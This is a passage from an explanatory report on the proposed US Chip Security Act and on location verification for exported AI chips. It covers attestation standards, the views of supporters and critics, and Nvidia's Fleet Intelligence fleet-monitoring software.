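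By early December the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 5 December, Congress hadn't passed the defence bill, and the wording could still change.

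The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a mechanism enabling "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the buyer's site count, so Commerce could comply without using attestation. But the techniques must be feasible on the date of enactment, which favours features that chips already have.

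The quoted requirement does not name DICE, SPDM or Caliptra, and there is no sign of another law that does. Policy papers on the bill also tend to describe functions rather than name standards. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software-based authentication as possible mechanisms. Technical papers on chip governance may well name the standards, but they aren't binding. Commerce could still choose SPDM when it writes the detailed rules.

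#### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that better tracking would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Commerce Department must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and approvals that let smugglers divert more chips. It argues that if officials could verify where chips are, they could approve more sales and focus investigators on suspicious cases. The group also says that location checks based on "pings", or signals from the chip, would protect privacy without enabling government surveillance.

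In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

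The demonstration on H100s and Nvidia's own tracking software make it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible. It is fairer to call them untested against smugglers, since the owners in the demonstration were cooperative.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that a location feature could make American chips less secure. The risk depends on the design. New firmware that accepts commands over the internet could give an attacker much more to exploit than a challenge that uses the chip's existing SPDM support, which adds little. A central register of chips and their locations would also be valuable to spies.

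Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits don't have to be random, so an owner who knows the date could bring missing chips back, or remove incriminating ones, before the inspectors arrive. For the same reason, the sampling calculation above works only if the owner can't prepare for the visit.

### Nvidia's fleet-verification software

Nvidia has started to require location checks from some customers without waiting for Congress. When it announced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, Nvidia described the service as optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry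 and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

The software repeats attestation daily or on demand and combines it with other data. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service estimates location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia's announcement doesn't describe the method or its accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how far a GPU could move before the service detected the move.

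Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the total. Nvidia says its own cloud fleet alone has hundreds of thousands. The service can't attest Hopper GPUs, so it provides weaker evidence of an H100's identity than of a Blackwell GPU's. Smugglers also have no reason to install it, so it is more likely to expose a customer who enrols GPUs and later moves them than one who diverts them before they are switched on.

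Nvidia doesn't present its Fleet Intelligence software as a complete answer to smuggling, and it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Huang (2026) says in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that the software helps to detect and prevent smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

The requirement also affects customers who follow the rules. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules add another layer of compliance for customers who have already passed background checks. He would accept Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for GPUs.

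Nvidia has published the source code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so customers can see what it collects, and says the program is read-only. Nvidia still judges each GPU, though the audits are meant to be a check on its own sales. Export officials could run their own verifier instead, but they would need a separate way to check each GPU's location.
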